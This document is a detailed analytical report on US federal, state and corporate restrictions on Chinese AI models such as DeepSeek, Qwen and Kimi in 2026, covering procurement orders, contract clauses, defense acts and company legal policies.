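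Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, falls in between. Congress named it in the same 2018 law as Huawei, and the FCC hasn't approved its new models since 2022. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) still lets dealers import and sell older approved cameras for uses the law doesn't cover, so a shop owner can probably buy one to watch the till. The FCC has suspended the part of its June ban that concerns critical infrastructure, because a court threw out the agency's definition of that term in 2024 and the agency hasn't adopted a new one. The House committees' proposed limits on Chinese models in critical infrastructure could be delayed by the same problem of defining the term.

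Adding Lenovo, WeChat and the cranes changes the record from five bans in five cases to five in eight. Neither figure is a usable probability, because neither the famous bans nor three other examples that come easily to mind are a fair sample. Officials have probably raised concerns about many other products that nobody remembers because nothing happened. A warning, or even a federal purchasing ban, makes a wider ban more likely, but we can't tell from these cases by how much.

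Whether substitutes are available seems to matter. When the FCC banned the older Huawei and Hikvision equipment, it relied partly on the wireless industry's statement that alternatives had become available. Ports had no alternative to Chinese cranes.

The FCC added all new foreign-made consumer routers to its Covered List in March 2026 (Reed, *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Routers to Covered List for National Security Reasons*). It added mobile robots and networked power inverters in July (The Hacker News, *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks*, 2026). These additions might suggest that bans are speeding up, but in both cases models that were already approved remained on sale.

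The drone, router, robot and inverter bans all depended on the FCC's power to approve equipment. A model that someone downloads doesn't need FCC approval, so the agency could restrict Chinese AI only inside a device, as it did similarly when it listed equipment with Kaspersky software built in. A robot that runs on Qwen could therefore be banned long before Qwen itself is.

### Would DeepSeek follow Kaspersky's timetable?

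DeepSeek's position in late 2026 is much like Kaspersky's in late 2017. A foreign government could compel the company to cooperate, and Homeland Security has told civilian agencies to remove its products, but private companies can still use them. If Commerce took as long to follow the removal order with a sales ban as it did with Kaspersky, a ban on DeepSeek would arrive in spring 2033.

If a ban comes at all, it will probably come before that date. When Homeland Security acted against Kaspersky in 2017, Commerce didn't yet have its ICTS powers. If Commerce opened a review of DeepSeek this month and took 34 months, as it did with Kaspersky, it would finish in October 2029, after this administration leaves office. If it moved as fast as it did on cars, it would finish in October 2027. Kaspersky was its first case against a single supplier, so a second should go faster.

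Politics could delay action against DeepSeek. When the United States banned Kaspersky in 2024, more than two years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it had little to lose in its relations with Moscow. Acting against DeepSeek would put the trade truce with China at risk. The decision to start a review is therefore much harder to predict than how long the review would take. Best Buy's managers couldn't have known in 2017 that a Kaspersky ban would take until 2024, and company lawyers are no better able to predict the timing of a DeepSeek ban now.

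The comparison also depends on how a company uses DeepSeek. Commerce objected to Kaspersky mainly because it was under Russian jurisdiction, had access to customers' data, and could install malicious software or withhold updates. DeepSeek's own app directly raises the same concerns about data and, in its case, Chinese jurisdiction. The app doesn't have the deep access to a computer that antivirus software needs, but DeepSeek can change the model behind it at any time. If a company runs a copy of the weights on an American server, only the concern about jurisdiction fully applies.

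Kaspersky's case supports the same distinction. The company offered to change its American operations and staffing, but the Commerce Department refused because employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems. When a company hosts DeepSeek's model itself, DeepSeek's employees have no such access.

One concern in the Kaspersky decision does also apply to downloaded models. Commerce worried that other companies built the software into their own products, sometimes under another name, so customers might not know they had it. The House chairmen have the same concern about products such as Composer 2.

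### What the precedents mean for a downloaded model

None of the wider bans made it illegal for ordinary customers to keep using a product they had already bought. The mandatory removals applied to government agencies and to carriers that took federal subsidies, and Section 889 pressured contractors through the terms of their contracts. A law against running a private copy of Kimi would go further than any of these, and it would be harder to enforce because there would be no update or repair service to cut off.

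Companies that rent Chinese models have less protection, because their host is a supplier and could drop the model, as the app stores dropped TikTok. Kaspersky's customers had about 100 days between the announcement of the ban and the end of updates. DoorDash could miss a similar deadline for its hardest-to-replace model unless it had started early or could move the model to its own servers. Each ban came after years of warnings, so DoorDash would have had plenty of time to prepare if it had taken such warnings seriously.

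The government probably won't pay companies to replace Chinese models. It compensated small carriers because Congress wanted to preserve their phone and internet service, but it offered nothing comparable to Kaspersky's customers. One security installer told the FCC that Hikvision products accounted for all of its revenue, and another dealer reported having $500,000 of them in stock. The agency replied that lost sales didn't outweigh its responsibility for national security. Start-ups that build on Qwen have more powerful allies than camera dealers do, but they would make much the same argument.

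The early withdrawals also give some support to Dean Ball's prediction that regulatory risk will drive cautious companies away. Sprint, AT&T and Best Buy each dropped a product years before the law would have required it. They were large companies that could buy or sell something else at little cost. Rural carriers had smaller budgets and kept buying Huawei equipment until Congress stepped in. If the pattern holds, banks will drop Chinese models early, and start-ups will keep using them until their hosting providers are forced to stop offering them.

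## Government purchasing rules and how they reach private companies

Existing restrictions on Chinese AI models mostly govern what public bodies buy and use. They reach private companies through contracts and usually affect only the work a company does for the government. Few of them apply to companies with no government customers.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Models covered | What it can require of a private company |
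|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | In force since July 2026 | DeepSeek's, and products built on them | Keep them out of work for civilian agencies |
| Defense act for 2026 | Law since December 2025 | DeepSeek's and some others | Keep them out of work for the Pentagon |
| Intelligence act for 2026 | Law since December 2025 | DeepSeek's | Remove them from national security systems it runs for intelligence agencies |
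| General Services Administration clause | In force since October 2026 | Potentially any foreign-controlled model | Meet terms on origin and control when selling AI to the government |
| Section 1260H list | In force, with a wider purchasing ban due in June 2027 | None directly; it names companies | Keep listed companies' products out of some Pentagon sales |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Not law | Any model on a new federal list | Nothing directly |
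| State device bans | In force in several states | DeepSeek's, sometimes others | Keep them off state equipment and networks |

### The order on DeepSeek

Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on July 24, 2026. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) reports that the public learned of the order almost three months later. DHS published it on October 20 as document 2026-21447 in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices.

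The order is a FASCSA order, issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law created an interagency council to judge whether a supplier endangers national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to the council. If the council recommends action, Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defense agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. Mullin's order therefore covers only civilian agencies, and excludes their national security systems and their systems for the most closely held intelligence.

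Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, reports that agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and drop their products from approved lists and online catalogs. Agencies must also immediately remove DeepSeek products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception.

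Most of the risks DHS describes come from using DeepSeek's own service. DHS warns that personal data could reach servers in China and that prompts typed by federal employees or vendors could reveal sensitive facts about government programs. It also cites security research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only one risk, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", clearly applies to a copy running on an American server. DHS has published no evidence of malware in the weights, but the order still covers self-hosted copies.

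An agency could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issuance. It had to give CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its mission, and CISA would decide. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the order was published. The agencies presumably knew about the order, but a vendor whose product they used may not have known in time to urge them to apply.

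The order doesn't bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A bank can keep using DeepSeek, and so can a federal contractor for work unrelated to the government.

### What counts as built on DeepSeek

DHS doesn't define "DeepSeek implementations", and the term has no settled meaning in AI research or procurement law. It plainly covers a chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's interface. It almost certainly also covers a product that runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data center, because DHS lists flaws in the models themselves among the risks.

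The order is harder to apply to models derived from DeepSeek's. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors suppress. The order probably covers this version, which is an American product made from DeepSeek's weights. It probably also covers the versions of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, since DeepSeek made them, even though the original weights came from Meta. It is much less clear whether the order covers a model that an American company trains partly on DeepSeek's answers without using any of its weights.

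Read literally, "developed using" DeepSeek could even cover ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. No agency could find all of it. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) already describes third-party products as a serious tracking problem. The sensible reading covers only products that contain a DeepSeek model or call one, but that is a guess about how agencies will apply the order, and a vendor that guesses wrong could lose a customer.

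### How the order binds a contractor

An order to agencies needs a contract clause to bind their suppliers. That clause is 52.204-30 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, and agencies have put it in nearly all new contracts since December 2023. *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide by the law firm PilieroMazza, explains that a contractor may not supply, or use in performing the contract, anything that an applicable order prohibits. The contractor must also check for new orders on SAM.gov, the website where companies register to sell to the government.

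The clause creates several duties, and they don't all start at the same time.

| Duty | What the contractor must do | When it applies to the DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with a bid | Confirm, after a reasonable inquiry, that the offer includes nothing under an order, or disclose what it includes | Bids to civilian agencies, once the order is on SAM.gov or in the solicitation |
| Prohibition | Keep covered products out of the work | New contracts; older ones after the agency modifies them |
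| Regular check | Search SAM.gov at least every three months | Any current contract with the clause |
| Report | Tell the contracting officer within three business days of finding a covered product, then send details of the remedy within ten more | Probably as soon as the contractor finds one, even under an older contract |
| Subcontract terms | Pass the prohibition and a duty to give notice to every subcontractor | From the start of the contract |

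The second row matters most for existing suppliers. According to Inside Government Contracts' account of the first public FASCSA order, the ban on supplying the product applies to new contracts and to existing ones once they are modified. DHS's 2026 action against DeepSeek therefore doesn't automatically put a vendor in breach of a three-year contract it won in 2025. But the vendor's customer still has to remove the product, so the vendor should expect a contract modification or an urgent call.

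The first order also shows that late publication is not unusual. It excluded Acronis, a Swiss security software company, from intelligence agencies' contracts. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that it took effect on July 11, 2025 and appeared on SAM.gov 69 days later, on September 18. DeepSeek's order did not appear in the Federal Register for 88 days. A vendor that bid for civilian work in August 2026 could have declared in good faith that it used nothing under an order, even though an unpublished order covered its product. Under the clause, contractors check SAM.gov and the contract itself for the orders that bind them, so an order that appeared in neither could hardly have bound that vendor. The vendor now has much less of an excuse, because newspapers around the world have reported the order.

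A "reasonable inquiry" requires a company to look for information it already has about what it supplies, but not to hire an auditor or conduct a formal internal audit. This standard works less well for AI than for routers, which are labeled with the maker's name. A company may have bought an AI feature from a supplier that never told it which model the feature uses, so it could inquire in good faith, find nothing, and still be supplying DeepSeek.

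The meaning of "use" is also unclear. The National Law Review noted after the Acronis order that contractors would have to "speculate" about its meaning until the officials who write the FAR explain it. The clause covers use in performing the contract, so a contractor whose marketing team drafts advertisements with DeepSeek is probably safe. The contractor runs a greater risk of violating the clause if an engineer uses DeepSeek to fix code that the company then delivers to an agency. Congress was stricter with Huawei. Section 889 can disqualify a contractor for relying on Huawei equipment even in systems unrelated to federal work. If Congress wanted to push Chinese models out of large companies without a general ban, a rule modeled on Section 889 would be the obvious way.

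The government is also rewriting the FAR. According to a notice from OPM, the federal personnel agency, the rewrite has simplified the requirements for these orders and moved them to a new part, FAR 40.204-1. Newer contracts may therefore carry a different clause with different deadlines, so a lawyer has to read the contract before relying on the table above.

### What a false statement could cost

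A contractor that breaks the clause risks losing the contract. If it also makes a false statement to get paid, it can be sued under the False Claims Act, and the government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees who know about the false statement can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

A company is liable only if it knew the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The falsehood must also have been material, which roughly means that it could have influenced the government's decision to pay. An agency under orders to remove DeepSeek could easily argue that a false statement about DeepSeek was material.

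A company is most at risk when its engineers know that a feature runs on a DeepSeek derivative but its sales staff certify that it doesn't. A vendor that asks its engineers, records their answers and tells the contracting officer about any doubt is in a much better position, even if it turns out to have misread "DeepSeek implementations". Because the term is so vague, asking the contracting officer about it in writing is probably the easiest protection.

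### One vendor, step by step

Suppose a small company sells case-management software to the Labor Department under a 2025 contract, and sells the same software to hospitals and insurers. One feature summarizes long files using a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The company trained this model further on its own examples, hosts it on rented American servers, and sends no data to China.

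The vendor's lawyer reads about the order and asks the engineers which models the product uses. On Monday, December 7, they find DeepSeek's name in the documentation that came with the weights. The lawyer then has to decide whether the order covers a derivative of a derivative. The careful choice is to treat the feature as covered, because DeepSeek made the version that the vendor downloaded and the agency has to remove third-party products as well as DeepSeek's own. The vendor could still argue that its model is mostly Meta's work and its own.

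If the contract has the older clause, the first report is due by Thursday, December 10. It identifies the contract, the order and the product, and describes any mitigation the vendor can already offer. A second report, due by December 24, explains what the vendor has done and how it will keep covered products out.

The prohibition may not apply yet, because the government asked for bids before the order existed. But the Labor Department has to remove the feature regardless of the contract's terms, and the deadline for an exception has probably passed. The vendor's quickest solution is to switch the feature off for the department, then restore it with a different model.

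The order doesn't stop the vendor from keeping the old model for its other customers, the hospitals and insurers, but it would then have to maintain and test two versions and make sure the government never received the wrong one. A large software company can manage that, but this vendor will probably replace the model everywhere. Its private customers would then lose a DeepSeek-based feature because of a rule that doesn't apply to them.

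The vendor might choose Qwen as the replacement. The DeepSeek order wouldn't prohibit that, since Alibaba, which makes Qwen, isn't affiliated with DeepSeek. But the vendor could later have to replace Qwen too, because newer contract terms cover more than one company.

### Qwen on the Federal Register's website

The Federal Register's website was using a Chinese model a month before it published the DeepSeek order. AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an Alibaba Qwen model that helped visitors browse public comments on proposed rules. The National Archives, which runs the site, took the tool down on September 16, around the time people began posting about it on social media. A week earlier, the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's models.

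Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called it "one of the most insane things I've ever seen." John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee, said that no federal body should use a Chinese model. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, saw no immediate cybersecurity risk, but said this depended on how the model was trained. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, thought the risk depended on whether data had left the government's systems for servers that Alibaba controls.

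Chander and Warner make the stronger argument about security. The comments were already public, so there were no secrets to leak. A slanted or manipulated summary of comments on a proposed rule would still have been a problem, but a much smaller one than sending personnel files to Hangzhou. The episode is more useful as evidence about compliance. If the government didn't notice a Chinese model on one of its own best-known websites, it will struggle to find Chinese models inside the products it buys. Removing DeepSeek wouldn't have fixed this, because the July order covers neither Alibaba nor Qwen.

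### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, has written the rule most likely to affect Chinese models other than DeepSeek's. The rule went through three quite different versions in 2026.

The first, GSA's March draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the draft prohibited contractors from using foreign AI in their government work. The ban covered every component, including open-source ones, and treated French or Canadian AI the same as Chinese AI.

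The June draft instead directed contractors to "maximize the use of" models that met certain tests, which Holland & Knight (2026) lists. An American company had to develop, manage and operate the model, and no foreign government could be in a position to compel disclosure of government data. A company under the influence or control of an adversary government couldn't develop or operate the core model. The draft was less strict about incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components.

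GSA released the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or other software in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, but Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contracting officer can still bring an internal tool within the clause.

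The final clause keeps requirements about a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Contractors don't have to pass those requirements to subcontractors for a "fully open" model, whose developer has published its code and training data as well as its weights. Nearly all well-known Chinese models don't qualify for this exception, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data. Most American open models don't qualify either, but they easily pass a test of foreign control.

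The DeepSeek order doesn't cover Composer 2, the Kimi-based model inside Cursor, but the clause might. If an agency bought Cursor through a GSA contract, someone would have to decide whether Moonshot's role in the base model meant that a company under foreign control had developed Composer 2, even though Anysphere, which operates the finished product, is American. Under the June draft's wording, the answer would have depended on whether the "core model" was Moonshot's or Anysphere's. Any ban on derivatives would face the same difficulty.

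According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), companies covered by the clause must also use best efforts to vet subcontractors, keep records of that vetting and report a material violation within 72 hours. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service and lets the government test a model for bias and safety and suspend its use at any time. GSA planned to add the clause in November to its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, where thousands of companies list their products, so it could soon apply to far more than a few AI specialists.

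Nvidia objected to the emphasis on who made a model. Its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, told GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA partly agreed, since the final clause now covers only subcontractors that handle government data. But it kept the origin terms, which suggests it doesn't think hosting a model in the United States fully resolves its concerns. The wording could change again during the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

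### What Congress has done and not done

Congress restricted DeepSeek in the defense and intelligence agencies before DHS acted for the civilian ones. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep AI made by DeepSeek, or by High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it, off its systems and devices. It also restricts contractors from using such AI on Pentagon contracts, with waivers for purposes such as research and testing. The section also addresses AI from other developers tied to China and other adversaries, so a defense contractor can't assume that replacing DeepSeek with Kimi would comply with the section.

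The intelligence act for 2026, passed as part of the same law, directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from national security systems, including those that contractors operate for the agencies. Together with the July order, these provisions cover most of the federal government. Each applies to different contracts, so a company that sells the same product to the Pentagon and the Labor Department has to check two sets of rules.

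The No Adversarial AI Act would be broader. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the select committee's senior Democrat, introduced it in June 2025, and Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters sponsored a Senate version. The bill would require the council that recommended the DeepSeek order to publish and regularly update a list of AI developed by companies from adversary countries. Agencies would have to exclude listed products, with exceptions for purposes such as research, testing and critical missions.

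The bill has not become law, and in November 2026 the House committees were still asking for Chinese models to be barred from federal systems. The bill would place no direct duty on private companies, but the list it would create might still influence them. No official catalog of Chinese models currently exists, and a corporate customer that wanted to exclude them could copy the government's list into its own contracts.

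The defense bill for fiscal 2027 is not law either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is time-stamped December 8, 2026, and has no bill number yet, so neither chamber could have voted on that text by then. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between House and Senate negotiators, so the wording is probably close to final.

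No section heading in the bill's procurement and research titles mentions Chinese AI models. The closest is Section 234, a pilot program on automated tools for protecting data in AI systems. Congress put last year's DeepSeek provisions in the cybersecurity title and the intelligence act, so a new restriction is more likely to appear there. Contractors will want to check the final version of both the cybersecurity title and the intelligence act, which is Division F of the new bill. Until the president signs the bill, only the 2026 provisions are binding.

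### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the 2021 defense act requires the Pentagon to publish a list of companies it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Being on the list isn't a sanction, so Americans can still buy a listed company's products, and the list doesn't mention AI models. Its effects come from later laws.

Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with a listed company or any company that a listed company controls. From June 30, 2027, it also can't buy another vendor's goods or services if they include a listed company's products. The second rule exempts components. A vendor could argue that a free copy of a Chinese model inside a larger program is a component, but Congress wrote the exemption with physical parts in mind, and it isn't clear how the Pentagon would apply it to model weights.

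Another law bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company whose lobbyists also work for a listed Chinese company. A software company that complies with every rule about AI models could still endanger its Pentagon contracts by hiring one of these lobbyists. Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* reports that defense contractors are struggling with the law because it defines lobbying broadly and the Pentagon's plans for applying it are unclear.

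The Pentagon added Tencent to the list in January 2025. In February 2026 it posted a new version that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. The withdrawn version had no legal effect, but it showed that officials had been ready to add Alibaba, and a later notice could do so at any time. A contractor that uses Alibaba's Qwen in products for the Pentagon should check the latest list in the Federal Register before each bid rather than rely on news reports from February.

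Even if the Pentagon listed Qwen's developer under Section 1260H, most Qwen users would be unaffected by the law, because it doesn't restrict what a private company runs for private customers. The listing would matter more as a warning, since a company's directors may be reluctant to approve a model from a developer the Pentagon officially calls a Chinese military company, even if the law allows its use.

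### State bans

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices within weeks of R1's release, and other states followed during 2025. Most of these bans, like the earlier ones on TikTok, apply to state-owned phones and computers and do not cover a private company's own equipment.

Virginia's governor went a little further in Executive Order 46, of February 11, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the reasons, including Chinese government access to user data, unencrypted transmissions and weak resistance to jailbreaking. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the order bars state contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on equipment the state owns or leases, and bars anyone from using it over a state-run wireless network. A consultant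 visiting a state office would break that rule by opening DeepSeek on a personal laptop connected to the office Wi-Fi, but not by using it on the same laptop through a phone connection.

These limits on private companies are narrow and easy to follow. A state could do much more through its purchasing, for example by refusing to buy software that contains any Chinese model. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills in early 2025 that covered other Chinese models as well as DeepSeek, but only on government devices. A vendor that sells to many states has to check each state's ban, since the bans differ in which models they name and whether they mention contractors.

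### Companies with no government customers

Four days after DHS published its order, *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) reported that experts think the order could influence how software firms, cloud providers and other businesses choose models. This is plausible for software firms that, like the case-management vendor, sell the same product to public and private customers.

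Federal purchasing rules could reach many private companies. The Labor Department usually estimates that companies doing business with the federal government employ about a fifth of American workers. Many other companies sell to those contractors, which will start asking them which models they use. A prime contractor finds it easier to ask every supplier for the same promise than to work out which ones handle government work, so a small firm two steps removed from any agency may have to promise that its product contains no DeepSeek. If the firm makes that promise in a contract, it is legally bound to keep it, even though no law required the promise.

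The cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft have long run separate data centers for government customers, so they can keep a Chinese model out of those and still offer it to everyone else. Current rules don't require them to do more. Start-ups that rent Kimi or Qwen from a large host should therefore notice little change from the DeepSeek order, unless the host drops the model to protect its reputation.

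OpenRouter's worldwide traffic figures are too broad to show whether the order is having this wider effect. A better test would be whether suppliers to federal contractors replace Chinese models over the next year, as old contracts expire and new ones include the GSA clause. Any such shift would appear in the questionnaires that companies send their vendors long before it appeared in token counts.

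## What company legal departments are doing

Company lawyers follow three broad policies on Chinese AI models. Some prohibit every model of Chinese origin, even on the company's own servers. Others allow the models on conditions, most often that they run on servers in the United States. A third group treats the models much like any other software. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many companies follow each policy. Most of the bans in news reports cover only DeepSeek's app, not its weights.

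### Bans on the DeepSeek app

Companies began blocking DeepSeek within days of R1's release. On January 31, 2025, the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that "hundreds" of companies, particularly those with ties to governments, had moved to block it. The estimate came from Nadir Izrael, chief technology officer of the security company Armis, and referred to Armis's own customers. Izrael said they worried most about data leaking to the Chinese government. The law firm Fox Rothschild also blocked DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg Law story cited in Kowatek's *‘Hundreds’ of companies are blocking DeepSeek over China data risks*.

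These companies had good reasons. DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed it to collect keystrokes, uploaded files and chat histories, store them in China and share them with public authorities. The security company Wiz had also found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing some users' chats. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem.

Security companies have published several figures on these bans, two of which appear in the Bloomberg report. The others come from Palo Alto Networks' *DeepSeek Unveiled* and Information Age's *DeepSeek, Grok among Australia's 10 most blocked AIs*, which uses data from the security company Netskope.

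| Company | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armis | Late January 2025 | Customers that had requested blocks on DeepSeek | About 70% |
| Netskope | Late January 2025 | Customers blocking the site entirely | 52% |
| Palo Alto Networks | January 1 to February 10, 2025 | "Block rate" for DeepSeek's chat service | 26% |
| Netskope, Australia only | June 2024 to July 2025 | Surveyed customers with a blanket ban on DeepSeek | Almost 70% |

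These figures all describe the security companies' own customers, who pay for tools to control what their staff can reach online and so are probably more cautious than most businesses. Palo Alto Networks' lower figure may measure something else, since a "block rate" could be the share of attempted visits stopped, rather than the share of companies with a ban.

The figures also don't show whether companies use Chinese model weights. A company that blocked DeepSeek's website but ran R1 in its own data center would count as banning DeepSeek. No published survey seems to have asked general counsel or security chiefs whether they allow Chinese weights, so the most important number for this question is missing.

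Blocking is also imperfect. Harmonic Security, which sells software that monitors what employees send to AI tools, recorded about 26,500 prompts to China-based tools in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek received the most files, 1,032. Harmonic Security's *All Organizations Now Have Employees Using China-Based AI Tools* reports that the material included 4,555 instances of information about mergers and acquisitions, 4,352 of source code and 2,528 of legal discussion. It is hard to say how common this is without the total number of prompts these employees sent to all AI tools, but a lawyer would worry about even one confidential merger document on a server in China.

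Blocking a website doesn't stop employees from running models they have downloaded. The *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) from Cyberhaven, another data-security software company, found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 50% of "endpoint-based" AI use in its 2025 data, which seems to mean AI running on employees' own computers. If so, engineers at some companies that think they have banned DeepSeek may be running Qwen, another Chinese model, on their laptops.

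### Companies that refuse the weights

The evidence that companies refuse to run Chinese models even on their own servers is mostly anecdotal. The best-known account is by Nathan Lambert, who helps build OLMo, an American family of open models. He wrote in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Interconnects, May 2025) that people greatly underestimate how many companies "cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek open models because they come from China."

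Some of these companies misunderstood the technology, but others knew that model weights can't send data to their developer. Lambert reports that the latter worried about the models' output. They feared that Chinese values might subtly influence their business systems, that code written by the models might contain backdoors, and that agents would run such code on company machines. A developer can't fully answer these worries without releasing its training data. Many people also expected the danger to grow as AI became more important to relations between the United States and China, so it seemed unwise to start depending on the models.

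Lambert calls this account "hearsay" and names no companies, and OLMo would benefit if businesses avoided Qwen. The account is more believable, though, because Lambert had been inclined to dismiss these fears and was shocked to learn how few companies were using the weights. It is now 19 months old. Many companies may still refuse the weights, but Menlo's survey of September 2026 suggests that most businesses that pay for open models do not refuse them.

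Few large American companies, if any, appear to have publicly announced a ban on all Chinese model weights. A company has little to gain from announcing a ban, and outsiders can't tell when it has simply decided not to use a model. The public case for caution comes more from security executives. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Fortune that start-ups using Chinese models risk "exposing proprietary code and user data to foreign surveillance" and overlook weaknesses in the models themselves (Sataua, 2026, *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*). Only the second concern applies when a company hosts the model itself.

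Lawyers who prohibit the models also have political reasons. In April 2026, the announcement of the House investigation included a statement that Airbnb and Anysphere's use of "Chinese Communist AI models" threatened critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)). No general counsel wants their own employer accused of this. By the end of July, the chairmen described the investigation as covering Chinese models in consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive commercial or personal information (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)). That description could include almost any large company that uses the models.

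A complete ban is also easy to explain in one line of a staff handbook, while a rule that allows Qwen on one cloud service but not another requires training and someone to answer questions.

### Companies that allow them on conditions

Microsoft has the best-documented policy of this kind. In late January 2025 it began offering R1 through a catalog on its cloud. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* describes the catalog as "trusted, scalable, and enterprise-ready". Two weeks later Microsoft (2025) warned customers that the separate DeepSeek app's data collection and security might not meet their requirements. It also advertised tools for finding out which outside AI apps employees were using.

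On May 8, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company didn't allow its employees to use the DeepSeek app. His reasons, according to Alper, a Reuters reporter, were that data could go back to China and that the app could produce content people would associate with Chinese propaganda. Microsoft had also kept the app out of its store, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use*.

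Hosting the model in Microsoft's cloud solves only the first problem, so Microsoft has tried to address the second by retraining the model. In June 2026 it was considering a modified version of DeepSeek V4 as a cheaper option for Copilot Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Copilot Cowork ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. According to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026), Microsoft had added safeguards and tried to reduce the model's bias. Using the model would have been optional, and customers' data would have stayed in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was also considering other open models.

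Retraining doesn't always have the intended effect. Lambert's May 2025 article cites tests by SpeechMap, a project that measures what models refuse to discuss. The versions of DeepSeek's models that Microsoft and Perplexity retrained engaged in American political speech only slightly more than the originals. Microsoft's version refused outright more often than any other model built on DeepSeek V3. A lawyer who makes retraining a condition should therefore ask for test results on the subjects the company's customers will raise.

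Getting a model through a cloud provider doesn't replace such tests. Just Security points out that Microsoft's documentation leaves customers to evaluate the risk and safety of models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly.

Airbnb described a similar policy to Reuters on November 18, 2026, after news of the government's disclosure plan. It said its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and it used "only a limited number of China-origin models", all open and run by approved American providers (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Airbnb did not explain in the statement how it measured "overwhelmingly". Even a limited number of models can handle a lot of work, as its Qwen-based customer service assistant shows.

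A public statement like this creates its own legal risk. If a team at Airbnb had quietly sent customer data to Alibaba's interface, the statement would have been false, and regulators or shareholders might have accused the company of misleading them. Making sure the rule is working is much harder than writing it, but lawyers need to do so before they approve such a statement.

### Companies that treat them like other software

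Companies in the third group choose models mainly for price and quality. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Coinbase and the online-shopping company Shopify had deployed models such as Qwen 3, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2 by July 2026 to cut costs and add features. DoorDash's co-founder and technology chief, Andy Fang, said the same month that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost".

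Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Fortune that companies will probably use a model if it is "cheap and capable enough" and they can run it locally, whether it comes from China or the United States. Atalan also thinks local hosting appeals to companies that don't want any outside provider to see their data, although the equipment might cost around $30,000.

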